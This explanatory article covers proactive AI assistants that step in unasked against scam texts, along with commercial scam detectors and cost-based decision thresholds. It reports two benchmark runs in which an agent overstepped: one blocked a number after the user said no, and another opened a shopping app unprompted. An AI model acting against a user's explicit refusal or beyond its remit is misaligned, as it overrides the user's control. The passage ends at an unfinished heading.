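# Unprompted intervention by AI assistants: when to act on a suspicious message without being asked

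## What does it mean for an assistant to step in unasked?

A proactive assistant is an AI assistant that can help without being asked. It runs on a phone or computer and tracks incoming messages, the time, the user's location and what is on the screen. Occasionally it responds to this information by giving a warning, asking a question or taking an action, which is called an unprompted intervention. Many of the tasks developers want these assistants to do are small, such as ordering the usual coffee when the user gets to the office or turning off the alarm on a Friday night. Guarding against fraud is riskier. If the assistant misses a scam, the user may lose money, and if it blocks the wrong person, the user may not find out for weeks.

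*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an assistant successfully steps in unasked. The benchmark tests AI assistants on an emulated Android phone, and the one in this run is a GUI (graphical user interface) agent, which operates the phone as a person does, by reading the screen and tapping. While the user is doing something else, a background notification alerts the agent to a new text message that looks suspicious. The agent opens the messaging app, selects the risky conversation, blocks the sender and reports the thread as spam. It has no special command for blocking people, so it uses general actions such as tapping at coordinates, long-pressing, scrolling, typing and going back. It can also wait or ask the user a question.

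### Four stages

An episode like this has four stages, and an assistant can fail at any one of them while doing well at the rest. First, the assistant must receive the notification and notice a possible threat in it. Second, it must decide whether to step in and how far to go. Third, it must carry out that decision by tapping through the interface to find the right thread and menu item and block the right sender. Finally, it must respond to the user's reaction, which might be to agree, refuse, undo the block, or ignore the whole thing.

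In the sequence that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent never asks the user a question, so the user's reaction plays almost no part. It matters much more in another of their runs, where the incoming text was "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The agent asked whether it should act, and the user simulator, a language model that plays the user in the test, told it no. The agent then reinterpreted the message as spam and blocked the number anyway, performing the taps correctly.

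Chen and colleagues sort failed runs into nearly the same categories: false passivity (the agent never takes a step that the situation called for), unwarranted intervention, failures to navigate the screen, and violations after the user has said no. False passivity, however, can arise at two stages. An agent that never registered the notification looks the same from outside as one that read it and judged it harmless, but the first needs better access to what is happening on the phone, while the second needs better judgement.

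Automation researchers drew similar distinctions long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and carrying out the decision, and treats how far to automate each as a separate choice. With the scam text, for instance, an assistant could read and analyse every message automatically and still leave the decision to a person. The list doesn't include the user's reaction, which matters more than usual in an unprompted intervention because it is the first thing the user has said on the subject.

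### Degrees of intervention

How far the assistant goes is the degree of intervention. For the suspicious text there are four.

| Degree | What the assistant does | What changes on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Shows nothing and keeps watching | Nothing |
| Warn | Tells the user that the text looks like a scam, and why | Nothing, apart from one more message to read |
| Ask | Proposes to block the sender and waits for an answer | Nothing until the user agrees |
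| Act | Blocks the sender and reports the thread | The sender can no longer reach the user |

*HALO* (2026), another test of proactive agents, contains a clear example of a warning. Its agents have a tool that sends the user a message, and their instructions state that the message brings back no reply or approval and carries out none of the steps it suggests. The instructions also require the message to explain a relevant finding or a concrete next step; repeating what happened or giving general advice is not enough. By that standard, "you have a text from an unknown number" hardly counts as a warning, while "this text claims to be from your bank, but your bank has always written from another number" would.

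Other papers divide the range differently. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, list silence, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the user is free to reject, so it includes a scam warning. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, list preparing, suggesting and executing. Preparing means gathering material without showing it to anyone, such as checking whether the sender is in the user's contacts, so to the user it looks like silence. KnowU-Bench gives its agents three strategies: act, propose something and wait for confirmation, or stay silent. A warning without a proposal doesn't fit any of these, so the benchmark is better evidence about asking and acting than about warning.

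The four degrees run from mild to drastic in their consequences, but the order is different for how much they interrupt the user. A block in the background disturbs the user less than a warning does, and a question disturbs more than either because it waits for an answer. A developer who wants an assistant that "bothers people less" could therefore unintentionally end up with one that acts more. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant that stays silent can keep observing, and a second text from the same sender may resolve doubts about the first.

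### Threat or no threat, intervention or silence

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out the basic accounting for a program that may act on a guess about its user. Either the user has the goal that the program suspects or does not, and either the program acts or it does not, which makes four outcomes. With a threat in place of the goal, they look like this:

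| | The assistant steps in | The assistant stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The message is a real threat | Warranted intervention | Missed threat |
| The message is harmless | False alarm | Warranted silence |

A false alarm is an intervention where none was warranted, and a missed threat is a real threat on which the assistant stayed silent. Warranted silence is easy to overlook because nothing happens, but it should be the most common of the four outcomes. As Tang and colleagues note, a proactive system watches an open stream in which most moments call for no service. Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome and used these values to derive how probable the goal must be for acting to be the better choice.

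The table doesn't distinguish degrees of intervention, so a mistaken warning about Bob's text and a mistaken block on Bob fall in the same cell. The warning takes a few seconds of the user's time and perhaps irritates them. The block cuts Bob off, so the user won't see the later messages that would reveal the error.

Replacing "goal" with "threat" raises a subtler problem. Horvitz's rows concerned what the user wanted, whereas whether a text is a scam is a fact about the text. Users usually want help when a text is a scam, but not always. Chen and colleagues run each proactive task for four invented users (a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother), and the same trigger can call for different decisions because their routines differ. The developer who received Bob's text had no habit that would justify stepping in over a new contact's number, so intervention was unwarranted however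 well the agent understood the message. Fraud leaves less room for such differences, since few people want a scammer to succeed. Still, a person might welcome a warning about a scam text but object to an assistant that deals with the sender on its own, so whether an intervention is warranted can depend on how far it goes as well as on the message.

### What "unprompted" means in practice

An assistant steps in unasked when it acts on the developer's instructions without a request from the user. Calling this "unprompted" is not literally accurate, because a language model produces nothing until it receives some text, and an assistant that watches notifications receives text all the time.

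Chen and colleagues say that their proactive tasks omit explicit instructions entirely. The user does give none, but the agent still receives a fairly long prompt. It contains a log of the user's activity over recent weeks, a description of the current situation, and a status line indicating that background monitoring is on. It also includes an instruction to decide whether anything needs doing and to use judgement in choosing among three responses: consult the user and proceed only after confirmation, do the task in the background without interrupting, or return to monitoring. The instruction does not mention scams or text messages.

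The corresponding instructions in *HALO* are more cautious. At each checkpoint the agent may keep observing, look something up in local records, or help, but it should intervene only when that is useful now. It must not guess at future events or make up records. The same model could plausibly behave differently under these two sets of instructions, so calling a model "too eager" or "too timid" can mislead without saying what its developer told it to do.

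Working products have standing instructions too. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses what its developers call a heartbeat. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the software prompts the agent every 30 minutes by default to read a checklist file and bring up anything that needs attention. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple desktop computers, reproduces the prompt, which instructs the agent to follow the checklist strictly, not to revive old tasks from earlier conversations, and to answer with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. The software discards that code before the user sees it. The heartbeat reaches the model as a user message, although no user typed it.

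So where does a request end and initiative begin? Tang and colleagues answer by making the matter relative to the instruction. On their definition an intervention is proactive if it meets four conditions:

- The system itself introduces something that the instruction did not already entail, such as the occasion for helping, the moment, a new subgoal, or a commitment to some outside action.
- It could have stayed silent or done something else.
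- It chose on the basis of beliefs about the user's aims, the surroundings and the consequences.
- Its objective includes a benefit that the user would endorse, or one for the task they share.

A timer a user sets does not meet this test, even though it goes off without a prompt, because the user chose both the trigger and the action beforehand.

The heartbeat falls somewhere between obedience and initiative, because a clock fixes when the agent looks, but the agent chooses whether anything it finds deserves attention. If the checklist said "tell me about every text from an unknown number", a warning about the scam text would follow from the rule. If it said "keep an eye on my messages", the agent would have to decide that the scam text was worth raising, and blocking the sender would go beyond the instruction. The same action can therefore count as obedience or initiative, depending on the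 checklist's wording.

Oh and colleagues use a looser definition, in which proactivity is anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs or problems "without an explicit request". They also distinguish what triggers this behaviour, which can be an outside event, a review that the agent starts itself, or a request already under way. The assistant could accordingly come across the scam text through a notification, during a periodic check, or while searching the user's messages for an address. In the last case, the user has asked for something, but not for a check on suspicious messages, so a warning would still be unprompted.

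### Spam filters, and the user who asks

An ordinary spam filter also works without a request for each message, but its makers fixed its task in advance. It applies the same test to every message, with a set response to each result. Tang and colleagues define proactive service by whether the trigger and the action still require a choice at the time, not by who speaks first. A filter is more complex than a timer because it judges content, sometimes very well, but it never has to decide whether a situation calls for help or what kind of help to give.

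The background monitor that caught the scam text on the KnowU-Bench phone also covers weather checks, weekend alarms and old screenshots. The agent has to work out from the situation which of these, if any, is called for, so it can make a wider range of mistakes than a spam filter can. In one run that gave it no reason to do anything, the agent assumed that the user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and began to browse.

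When a user asks "is this a scam?", the assistant has a different and in some ways easier job. The user has already noticed the message, has decided it matters, and is waiting for an answer, so the assistant has to respond and needn't worry about interrupting. A wrong answer can still do harm, but the user can weigh it against the message in front of them.

Whether an assistant was asked to act is also separate from how much it does on its own. If the user says "block this number", the assistant may carry out the whole job alone, but it is still responding to a request. An assistant can also give a one-line warning unprompted, without changing anything on the phone. Tang and colleagues distinguish initiative from autonomy for this reason.

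Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, credit the idea of handing computer tasks to agents in the interface to people such as Nicholas Negroponte, writing in 1970, and Alan Kay, writing in 1984. By the 1990s researchers were building prototypes of these "interface agents". Maes and Kozierok objected that rules for sorting email require the user to notice when a rule would help and then write it. Their own mail agent learned by watching its user, offered suggestions when it was fairly confident, and acted without asking when it was more confident. Lieberman (1997), in *Autonomous Interface Agents*, defined such an agent by its ability to change what is on the screen "without explicit instruction from the user". Horvitz then described LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and chose whether to do nothing, ask about an appointment, or go ahead with the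 calendar. Each of these programs worked within one or two applications, while the language-model agents in KnowU-Bench face much the same choice across 23 apps, with access to the user's messages, contacts and shopping accounts.

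## How does an assistant notice a threat in the background?

How well an assistant can judge a suspicious text depends first on how much of it the assistant receives. Suppose the text claims to come from the user's bank, warns that their account will close within the hour and ends with a link. A scam checker built into the messaging app can read the whole conversation. A separate assistant usually starts from the background notification, which often contains only a preview that may cut off before the link.

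### What a notification exposes

AntiScam Pango, an experimental scam-warning app from Singapore's government, works entirely through Android's notification listener, a built-in feature that lets one app see other apps' notifications as they arrive. The app sees only the preview text of new messages. It cannot open the messaging apps or see anything from before it was installed.

An app that reads notifications cannot scan a message that does not produce one. According to AntiScam Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?*, a message may go unscanned when the user has muted the chat or is already reading the conversation as it arrives. The second gap is a problem because someone in a live exchange with a scammer probably has the conversation open. AntiScam Pango also covers only SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram, so it does not check for scams on Signal or Instagram. It has no iPhone version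 because iOS has no similar feature for reading notification text.

Some scam checkers need more than notification access. The security company Bitdefender also requires SMS and accessibility permissions for its Android scam protection. The accessibility permission, which exists for screen readers and similar aids, lets an app read the screen and press buttons. A GUI agent like the one on the KnowU-Bench phone can open the thread and read all of it, including the missing link and any earlier messages. But this may mark the text as read, and it gets in the way if the user is holding the phone. An agent that opens only suspicious threads still has to judge from the preview which threads are suspicious.

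A notification can itself be a scam. Websites can ask for permission to send notifications, and Bitdefender warns that harmful ones may appear to come from the Android system. Chrome on Android uses a model on the phone to check website notifications. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* explains that Chrome replaces a suspicious notification with a warning, after which the user can unsubscribe, view the content or allow that site in future.

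### Which signals suggest a scam

The sender is the easiest thing to check. WhatsApp's and Google's message detectors ignore anyone in the user's contacts. This avoids many pointless warnings about friends and family, but it also exempts a friend whose account a criminal has taken over. AntiScam Pango checks saved contacts too. Its *Will the app warn me about someone in my contacts?* explains that accounts can be taken over and that a scam under a familiar name is especially convincing. Its *What are the optional permissions* recommends letting the app read the contact list to reduce extra alerts, though the app still flags suspicious content whether or not the sender is a contact. An unknown number is weak evidence on its own, since Bob's text about his new number also came from one.

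Software can compare a link's address with lists of known malicious sites, but those lists lag behind scammers who register a new address for each campaign. Most public advice mentions urgency and requests for money or one-time codes, but these signs need context. Real banks send urgent fraud alerts, and companies routinely text login codes. A text asking the user to pass on a code is a strong warning sign, but a preview that stops after "your code" doesn't show whether the message delivers a code or asks for one.

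A detector combines these signals into a score. Some systems use fixed rules, but newer ones learn how much weight to give each signal from examples of scams and ordinary messages. A score of 0.8 is a calibrated probability only if about 80% of the messages that receive it are scams. A detector can rank messages sensibly by risk even if its scores aren't calibrated.

### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

In August 2026, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, published a technical overview of Scam Alert, which was then in a limited test release. Scam Alert is a small classifier that runs on the phone once the user turns it on. Meta trained it on patterns from scam conversations that users had reported.

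At that point the app downloads the model separately, which lets Meta update it without releasing a new version of WhatsApp. The model then classifies incoming messages from people outside the user's contacts, based on their wording and the structure of the conversation. If it rates a message as a likely scam, the user sees a warning in the chat, but the sender doesn't. Scam Alert only warns the user, who can then block the sender, report them or carry on talking.

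A user who thinks the warning is wrong can mark the chat as trusted, which removes the warning and stops Scam Alert from flagging that chat again. The user can also choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages they received in the chat, to help improve accuracy. Once Bob's chat is trusted, his second text shouldn't set off the same false alarm as his first. But a patient scammer can exploit this by winning the user's trust once, then bringing up money weeks later without triggering a warning.

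Because Meta chose to leave message content on the phone, its engineers can't read flagged messages to check whether the warnings were right. Instead, they count how many warnings appeared and how often users responded by trusting the sender or by blocking and reporting. Each phone adds up its own counts and sends the totals at random times, without a device identifier. A sealed server environment merges the totals, drops any result with too few contributors, and adds random noise (a technique called differential privacy) so that no single person's data noticeably changes the published total.

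Together, the warning counts and action counts estimate only precision, the share of warnings that were warranted. Meta writes that the warning counts are essential for measuring precision and the action counts for measuring the false-positive rate. But the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the model wrongly flags, so calculating it also requires the number of harmless messages the model checked, which neither count includes. The counts also leave out missed threats, because the user gets no warning to respond to.

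Even as an estimate of precision, the counts are accurate only if users judge their chats correctly. Someone who believes the scammer will mark the chat as trusted, and the correct warning then counts as a false alarm. This will happen more often with more persuasive scams, so Meta could end up making the detector less sensitive to the scams that work best.

Meta also publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that outside researchers can test it on their own messages. Scammers can also run these tests, rewording a message until its score drops. Meta plans to reward researchers who report systematic ways to evade the model, which should help, but a weakness can be fixed only after someone has found it.

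### Google's alerts in Messages

Google launched Scam Detection for its Messages app in March 2025. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes how a model on the phone checks conversations with people outside the user's contacts and keeps checking after the first message. When the model finds a suspicious pattern, it warns the user, who can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. Unlike WhatsApp's feature, Scam Detection is on by default, so it also reaches people who would never look for it in the settings.

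During 2026 Google moved this work to larger models. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced that the newest flagship phones in the US, Canada and the UK would use an on-device version of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, to recognise fake job offers and romance scams. Then in October came an optional setting called Enhanced protection. With this switched on, the text from the supposed bank would go through several checks, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, sets out:

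- Gemini models in Google's cloud assess the context of the conversation and try to identify what the unknown sender is after.
- Gemini Nano, a smaller model on the phone, assesses an unfamiliar link before the user taps it, with the help of live information from the web.
- If the user goes to open a link from a number outside their contacts, a redesigned warning gives them more time and more context.

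According to Simons (2026), in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*, the link check is meant to catch malicious sites, including those too new to appear on lists of known ones. It requires a recent phone, such as a Pixel 10 or a Galaxy S26.

A related feature puts a "likely scam" label on the notification itself, before the user opens the chat. Tapping the label brings up advice, such as not to share personal information or open attachments. The feature began on Google's Pixel phones, and in October Google announced that it was extending it to phones from other makers, including Motorola, OnePlus, Oppo and Xiaomi. Of all these features, it comes closest to having no downside, because the notification would have appeared anyway and the label adds no interruption.

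For text messages, all of these features only warn the user. For phone calls, Android can also hang up on a caller who claims to be from a participating bank and fails a check. On 2 December, *Google is cracking down on AI scams* (Wood, 2026) reported another round of Android protections.

### Scams that take days

Google's example of the October feature has none of the usual signs of a scam, such as a link, a deadline or a request for money. As InternetUA's *Gemini тепер розпізнаватиме шахрайські повідомлення на Android* (2026) retells it, a stranger sends a photo with a dog, apparently meant for someone else. When the recipient replies that this is the wrong number, the stranger keeps chatting and asks for the recipient's name. Plenty of honest people have texted a wrong number and been friendly about it.

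Older spam filters mainly try to stop a message before any conversation begins, so a harmless opening gets past them. In romance baiting, also known as "pig butchering", the scammer builds a relationship over a long period before proposing a fraudulent investment. Each message along the way could belong to an ordinary friendship, but the sequence is suspicious when a stranger writes, apparently by accident, grows close unusually fast, and turns out to know a lot about cryptocurrency.

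A detector that scores every message separately may never warn of a scam, even when the messages together are strong evidence of one. Suppose each message is 1.5 times as likely to come from a scammer as from an ordinary stranger. Each message on its own is weak evidence. If the messages were independent, ten of them together would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to come from a scammer. Messages in a real conversation depend on one another, so the true figure would grow more slowly.

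Reading the whole conversation helps only while the detector has access to it, and long scams tend to outlast that access. After a week of friendly chat, the victim may well save the number, and WhatsApp's and Google's detectors both skip conversations with saved contacts. Google also describes scammers who persuade people to switch to another messaging app, which leaves the first app's detector with only the harmless beginning.

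Singapore has lost more than 4 billion Singapore dollars to scams since 2019, and 80% of that went to criminals who befriended their victims, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 14 October 2026) presents a system that Google DeepMind has developed with GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It runs small versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, on the phone and sends no data to the cloud. Wong (2026), in *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations*, attributes AntiScam Pango to the same two organisations, and the app appears to be the public version of this system.

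Posttoday describes two stages. A low-power filter checks incoming messages. When it flags a risky one, the Gemma model analyses the conversation in more depth and immediately warns the user if the analysis indicates that the other person is probably a scammer. The developers adapted Gemma to local fraud using anonymised scam reports. The filter is necessary because running a language model on every message would drain the battery, but it also means that Gemma analyses only the conversations the filter flags. The dog photo would probably not trigger the filter, in which case Gemma would not examine the conversation until a later message did.

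Relying on notifications also limits the app. Notifications show what other people send, so a detector that works from them would mostly get previews of incoming messages rather than the victim's replies, such as "Yes, I've transferred it". According to Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026), the app also mainly recognises texts in English, in a country where many people chat in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil too.

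### A general agent: Qwen-UI-Agent

A general agent receives the scam text mixed with delivery updates, calendar reminders and family chats. Qwen-UI-Agent (July 2026), a GUI agent from Alibaba's Qwen family of models, processes these notifications in short windows. It weighs whether to intervene, prepares low-risk actions first, and remembers the user's feedback for later decisions.

Several notifications read together can reveal a threat that none of them shows alone. A login code from the bank is routine, and a stranger who asks the user to forward a code sent to them by mistake might just be careless. If both messages arrive within a minute, someone is almost certainly trying to get into the account. But an agent that collects notifications over a set window before assessing them will warn the user too late if they tap a malicious link before the window closes. A short window also won't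 catch a romance scam that unfolds over three weeks, unless the agent keeps some record of the sender's earlier messages.

Preparing before acting works well for a suspicious text. If the text claims to be from the user's bank, the agent could look up how the bank has written in the past. The user would lose nothing if the text proved genuine, and the agent would have more evidence than the preview when choosing whether to warn the user or block the text.

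Feedback memory raises the same problem as WhatsApp's trusted chats, possibly on a larger scale. WhatsApp's button silences warnings about only one conversation. But if a user refuses an agent's proposal to block Bob, the agent could remember that Bob is fine, that this user dislikes blocking, or that this user doesn't want to hear about unknown numbers. The last memory would also stop the agent from warning the user about the scam text.

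### How often do detectors get it wrong?

Meta and Google both announced their features without an error rate. Google says Android's defences protect users from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages every month. That figure counts everything Android blocked or warned about, including false alarms, so a detector that flagged messages more readily would produce a higher total. Google also cites a study it paid for, in which the cybersecurity firm Leviathan Security Group found that a Pixel 9 Pro did better than an iPhone, a Samsung and a Xiaomi phone. The study compared the built-in protections of whole phones, so it is little help in estimating how often a given text warning is right.

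Posttoday reports that the Singapore system identifies scammers with 89% accuracy, but it doesn't describe the test messages or define accuracy. The figure might be the share of all messages that the system classified correctly, or the share of its warnings that were warranted.

These readings differ widely. Under the first, a system with 89% accuracy would make 110 mistakes in a test of 500 scams and 500 harmless messages. If all the mistakes were missed threats, it would overlook 22% of scams and never raise a false alarm. If all were false alarms, it would catch every scam but wrongly flag 22% of harmless messages, more than people would tolerate on a real phone. If only 100 of the 1,000 messages were scams, a detector that never gave a warning would be 90% accurate.

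Developers can't decide from a single accuracy figure whether to let an assistant warn users, let alone block messages. They need at least separate figures for missed threats and false alarms, and a description of the harmless messages in the test. The description matters because scams are easy to distinguish from chat about dinner plans, but an assistant has to distinguish them from genuine bank alerts, delivery notices and wrong-number messages. For conversational scams, the timing of the warning also matters. If a test checks only whether the detector reached the right answer, a detector can get full marks even when it identifies the scammer after the victim has sent the money.

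Even then, results from a balanced test wouldn't carry over directly to an ordinary inbox, where scams are much rarer. GovTech tells its users that the AI will sometimes miss scams and sometimes flag legitimate messages, so they should slow down when they see an alert but not assume a message is safe without one.

### The privacy cost of constant reading

To find one scam text, an assistant has to read many messages that aren't scams, including medical news, arguments and login codes. The phone's owner may have agreed to this, but the people who wrote the messages never did.

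Running the model on the phone removes the largest risk, which is a company server holding everybody's messages. According to AntiScam Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?*, the app can scan without an internet connection. A message leaves the phone only if the user reports it, after seeing exactly what they are about to send. An analytics setting, off by default, sends aggregated information about scam patterns but no message contents.

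The app keeps scanned messages on the phone so that the user can look back at them. Users can choose to keep them for 7, 14 or 28 days, according to AntiScam Pango's *How long are scanned messages saved on my phone?* This makes the phone itself the weak point, because a jealous partner or a thief who gets into it while it is unlocked may find a second copy of the user's messages.

The permissions that scam checkers request are also a hazard. Smartprix's *Google running pilot to combat financial scams on sideloaded apps* describes an earlier trial in Singapore in which Android automatically blocked apps downloaded from the internet if they requested permission to read texts or notifications or to use the accessibility features. Fraudsters want those permissions so that they can steal one-time passwords and hide alerts from genuine apps. People who get used to granting them to a real security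 app may be easier to fool with a fake one.

On-device processing also doesn't restrict what the model looks for. One quiet update could make a scanner inside an encrypted messaging app start searching for political content, so Meta has built safeguards to make such a change visible. It records every version of the Scam Alert model on a public ledger that allows additions but no edits. An outside company, Cloudflare, signs each version, and the app doesn't load a model that fails the checks. The download server can't identify who is requesting the model, so Meta can't send a special version to one person. Users can also look up which messages the model flagged and which version was running. Meta could still publish a model with a different purpose, but it would have to do so publicly.

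Small models on phones are also weaker than large ones in data centres, and Google's Enhanced protection gives up some privacy to use a better model. It sends message context to Private AI Compute, part of Google's cloud, where Google says the data is encrypted and inaccessible even to Google. This requires more trust than an app that works in flight mode, though users may already be trusting Google with more than they realise. When the original on-device feature came out, The Stack quoted a statement in which Google reserved the right to briefly process unencrypted messages when looking for spam, and to train its models on the resulting signals. Ordinary SMS is unencrypted, so the text from the supposed bank could fall under that statement.

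AntiScam Pango requires a fairly good phone because it keeps everything on the device. GovTech recommends at least 8 GB of memory for it and advises most people to instead use ScamShield, an older government app that blocks calls and filters texts from numbers already reported as scams. ScamShield relies on the sender's number, so it needs less access to the phone but can't stop a scammer whose number nobody has reported yet.

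## How should it choose between silence, a warning, a question and an action?

The best response to a suspicious message depends on how much harm each option could cause, as well as how likely the message is to be a scam. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that the text from the supposed bank is a scam at 40%. The text is more likely to be genuine, but silence would still be a poor choice because an emptied account is far worse than a needless warning. The standard approach in decision theory is to pick the option with the lowest expected loss. For each option, the assistant takes the loss if the message is a scam and the loss if it is harmless, multiplies each by the probability of that case, and adds the results.

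### The rule for two options

Take a choice between silence and one kind of intervention, and let p be the calibrated probability that the message is a threat. Stepping in is a mistake when the message is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Silence is a mistake when the threat is real, so its expected loss is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed threat. Stepping in is therefore better when

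p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. If a missed threat does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they can be measured in any unit. *PRISM* (2026), a system for proactive agents, builds on a version of this rule.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that the rule can favour acting on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing is worth $20 if the payment is fraudulent and costs $20 in annoyance if it isn't. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about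 4%, but a $50 payment only above about 23%. By the same logic, an assistant should be quicker to step in over a text that puts the user's savings at risk than over one that involves only a small delivery fee.

Elkan also warns that people often measure such costs inconsistently, from different starting points. With a scam text, counting the user's saved money as a benefit of blocking and its loss as a cost of silence would count the same money twice.

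Chow had earlier added the option of declining to decide, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining. The system should answer "yes" when p is above 1 − c, "no" when p is below c, and decline in between. If c is 0.2, it declines whenever p is between 20% and 80%. When a system declines, a person usually has to look at the case, so for an assistant, declining corresponds roughly to asking the user. This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad, even though a needless block and a theft are not.

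Horvitz included asking as an option and allowed the harm of an unwanted action to differ from the harm of failing to take a wanted one. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of each option is a straight line, and the best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. A question does less harm than an unwanted action but is worth less than a wanted one, so asking is usually best at intermediate probabilities. This produces two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

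LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling program, used these two thresholds. Its classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 emails, estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and withdrew after a delay that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of picking one. Its mistakes did little harm, because the user only had to close a window.

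### Four options for one text

The same method works with four degrees of intervention. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units, with the loss from silently letting a scam through set at 100.

| Option | Loss if scam | Loss if harmless | Expected loss | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 100 | 0 | 100p | below 1.4% |
| Warn | 30 | 1 | 1 + 29p | 1.4% to 11.8% |
| Ask | 15 | 3 | 3 + 12p | 11.8% to 63% |
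| Block | 5 | 20 | 20 − 15p | above 63% |

A warning still leaves a loss of 30 because some users will ignore it. Even a correct block leaves a loss of 5 because the scammer may try again from another number. These figures assume that the assistant blocks the right sender.

The boundary between asking and blocking is the probability at which their expected losses are equal:

3 + 12p = 20 − 15p
27p = 17
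p ≈ 0.63

At 40%, the assistant should ask a question, because asking has an expected loss of 7.8, compared with 12.6 for a warning, 14 for a block and 40 for silence.

The right choice depends as much on the available options as on the losses. If the assistant could only block or stay silent, it should block at any probability above 17%, because silence would leave the user unprotected. Adding warnings and questions raises that threshold to 63%. If a developer leaves them out to keep the product simple, the assistant should therefore block far more often, and mostly on weaker evidence.

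Now suppose the text, if harmless, might come from a hospital. Blocking a hospital could make the user miss an appointment, so that loss rises from 20 to 200. A false warning or question might also make the user distrust a real appointment reminder, so the loss from each rises by 4. The boundaries then depend on what share of similar harmless texts come from hospitals.

| Boundary | No hospital texts | One harmless text in ten is from a hospital | All harmless texts are from hospitals |
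|---|---|---|---|
| Silence to warning | 1.4% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Warning to asking | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Asking to blocking | 63% | 78% | 95% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that a hospital is involved means the assistant should be considerably more certain that a message is malicious before blocking it. That chance makes warning and asking worse by the same amount, so the threshold for choosing between them stays the same.

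### Is it worth finding out more first?

Before deciding, the assistant could gather more evidence by looking up how the bank has written before or waiting for the sender's next message. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies an old idea from decision theory to such cases. The value of a piece of information is how much it is expected to improve the final decision, and the information is worth getting only if that value outweighs the drawbacks of getting it.

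The text in the earlier example had a 40% chance of being a scam. If the assistant could find out for certain, it would block the text if it was a scam and ignore it otherwise, which would cut the expected loss by 5.8 units, from 7.8 to 2. At a probability of 0.5%, certainty would cut the expected loss by only about half a unit, so hardly any check that bothered the user would be justified. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses this reduction, which it calls expected regret, to model when people ask clarifying questions. It predicts that uncertainty prompts questions mainly when a mistake would cause a large loss.

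Real checks are less conclusive. Suppose 90% of scam texts come from a number the bank has never used, but so do 20% of genuine ones. If the number is new, the probability of a scam rises from 40% to 75% and the assistant should block. If the bank has used the number before, the probability falls to about 8% and a warning is enough. Averaged over both results, the expected loss drops from 7.8 to about 5.9, so an assistant that can run this check silently should do so. If the proportions were 60% and 50%, the probability would be 44% for a new number and 35% for a known one. The assistant would ask the user either way, so the check wouldn't reduce the expected loss.

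Waiting for another message can provide information, as a check does, but the scam may succeed in the meantime. Even if the next message were certain to settle the matter, waiting would be better than asking now only if the scam had less than about a 15% chance of succeeding before that message arrived. The chance is probably higher than that for a text with a link and a one-hour deadline, but it is far lower for a photo of a dog from a wrong number, because the photo itself can't lose anyone money. Tang and colleagues therefore treat silence as including the option to step in later, which gives it a higher value than it has in the table.

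Waiting for more messages doesn't always help, because a lonely stranger who keeps chatting looks more like a scammer as time goes on. The detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reads whole conversations. On the LoveFraud02 dataset, it first flagged the scams it caught at a median of the sixth turn. It also raised false alarms on 4 of 150 harmless conversations, all wrong-number exchanges that the stranger had prolonged.

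Direct questions can bring out evidence faster. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, built a detector for calls in which bank staff ask customers about a suspicious payment. They trained it to hold off on a verdict during greetings and identity checks, then give one as soon as the customer mentions a revealing detail, such as a utility company that asked for gift cards.

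An assistant can also learn what the user wants by acting first, if the user can easily correct a mistake. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), an assistant compared asking about an ambiguous request with answering it and letting the user object. When corrections were easy, asking first often added nothing. In the scam example, suppose a prominent "undo" button cut the loss from a false block from 20 to 8. The assistant should then block whenever the probability of a scam is above 33%. But this assumes the user notices the mistake, which is hard when the message never arrives.

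### What if the user is busy?

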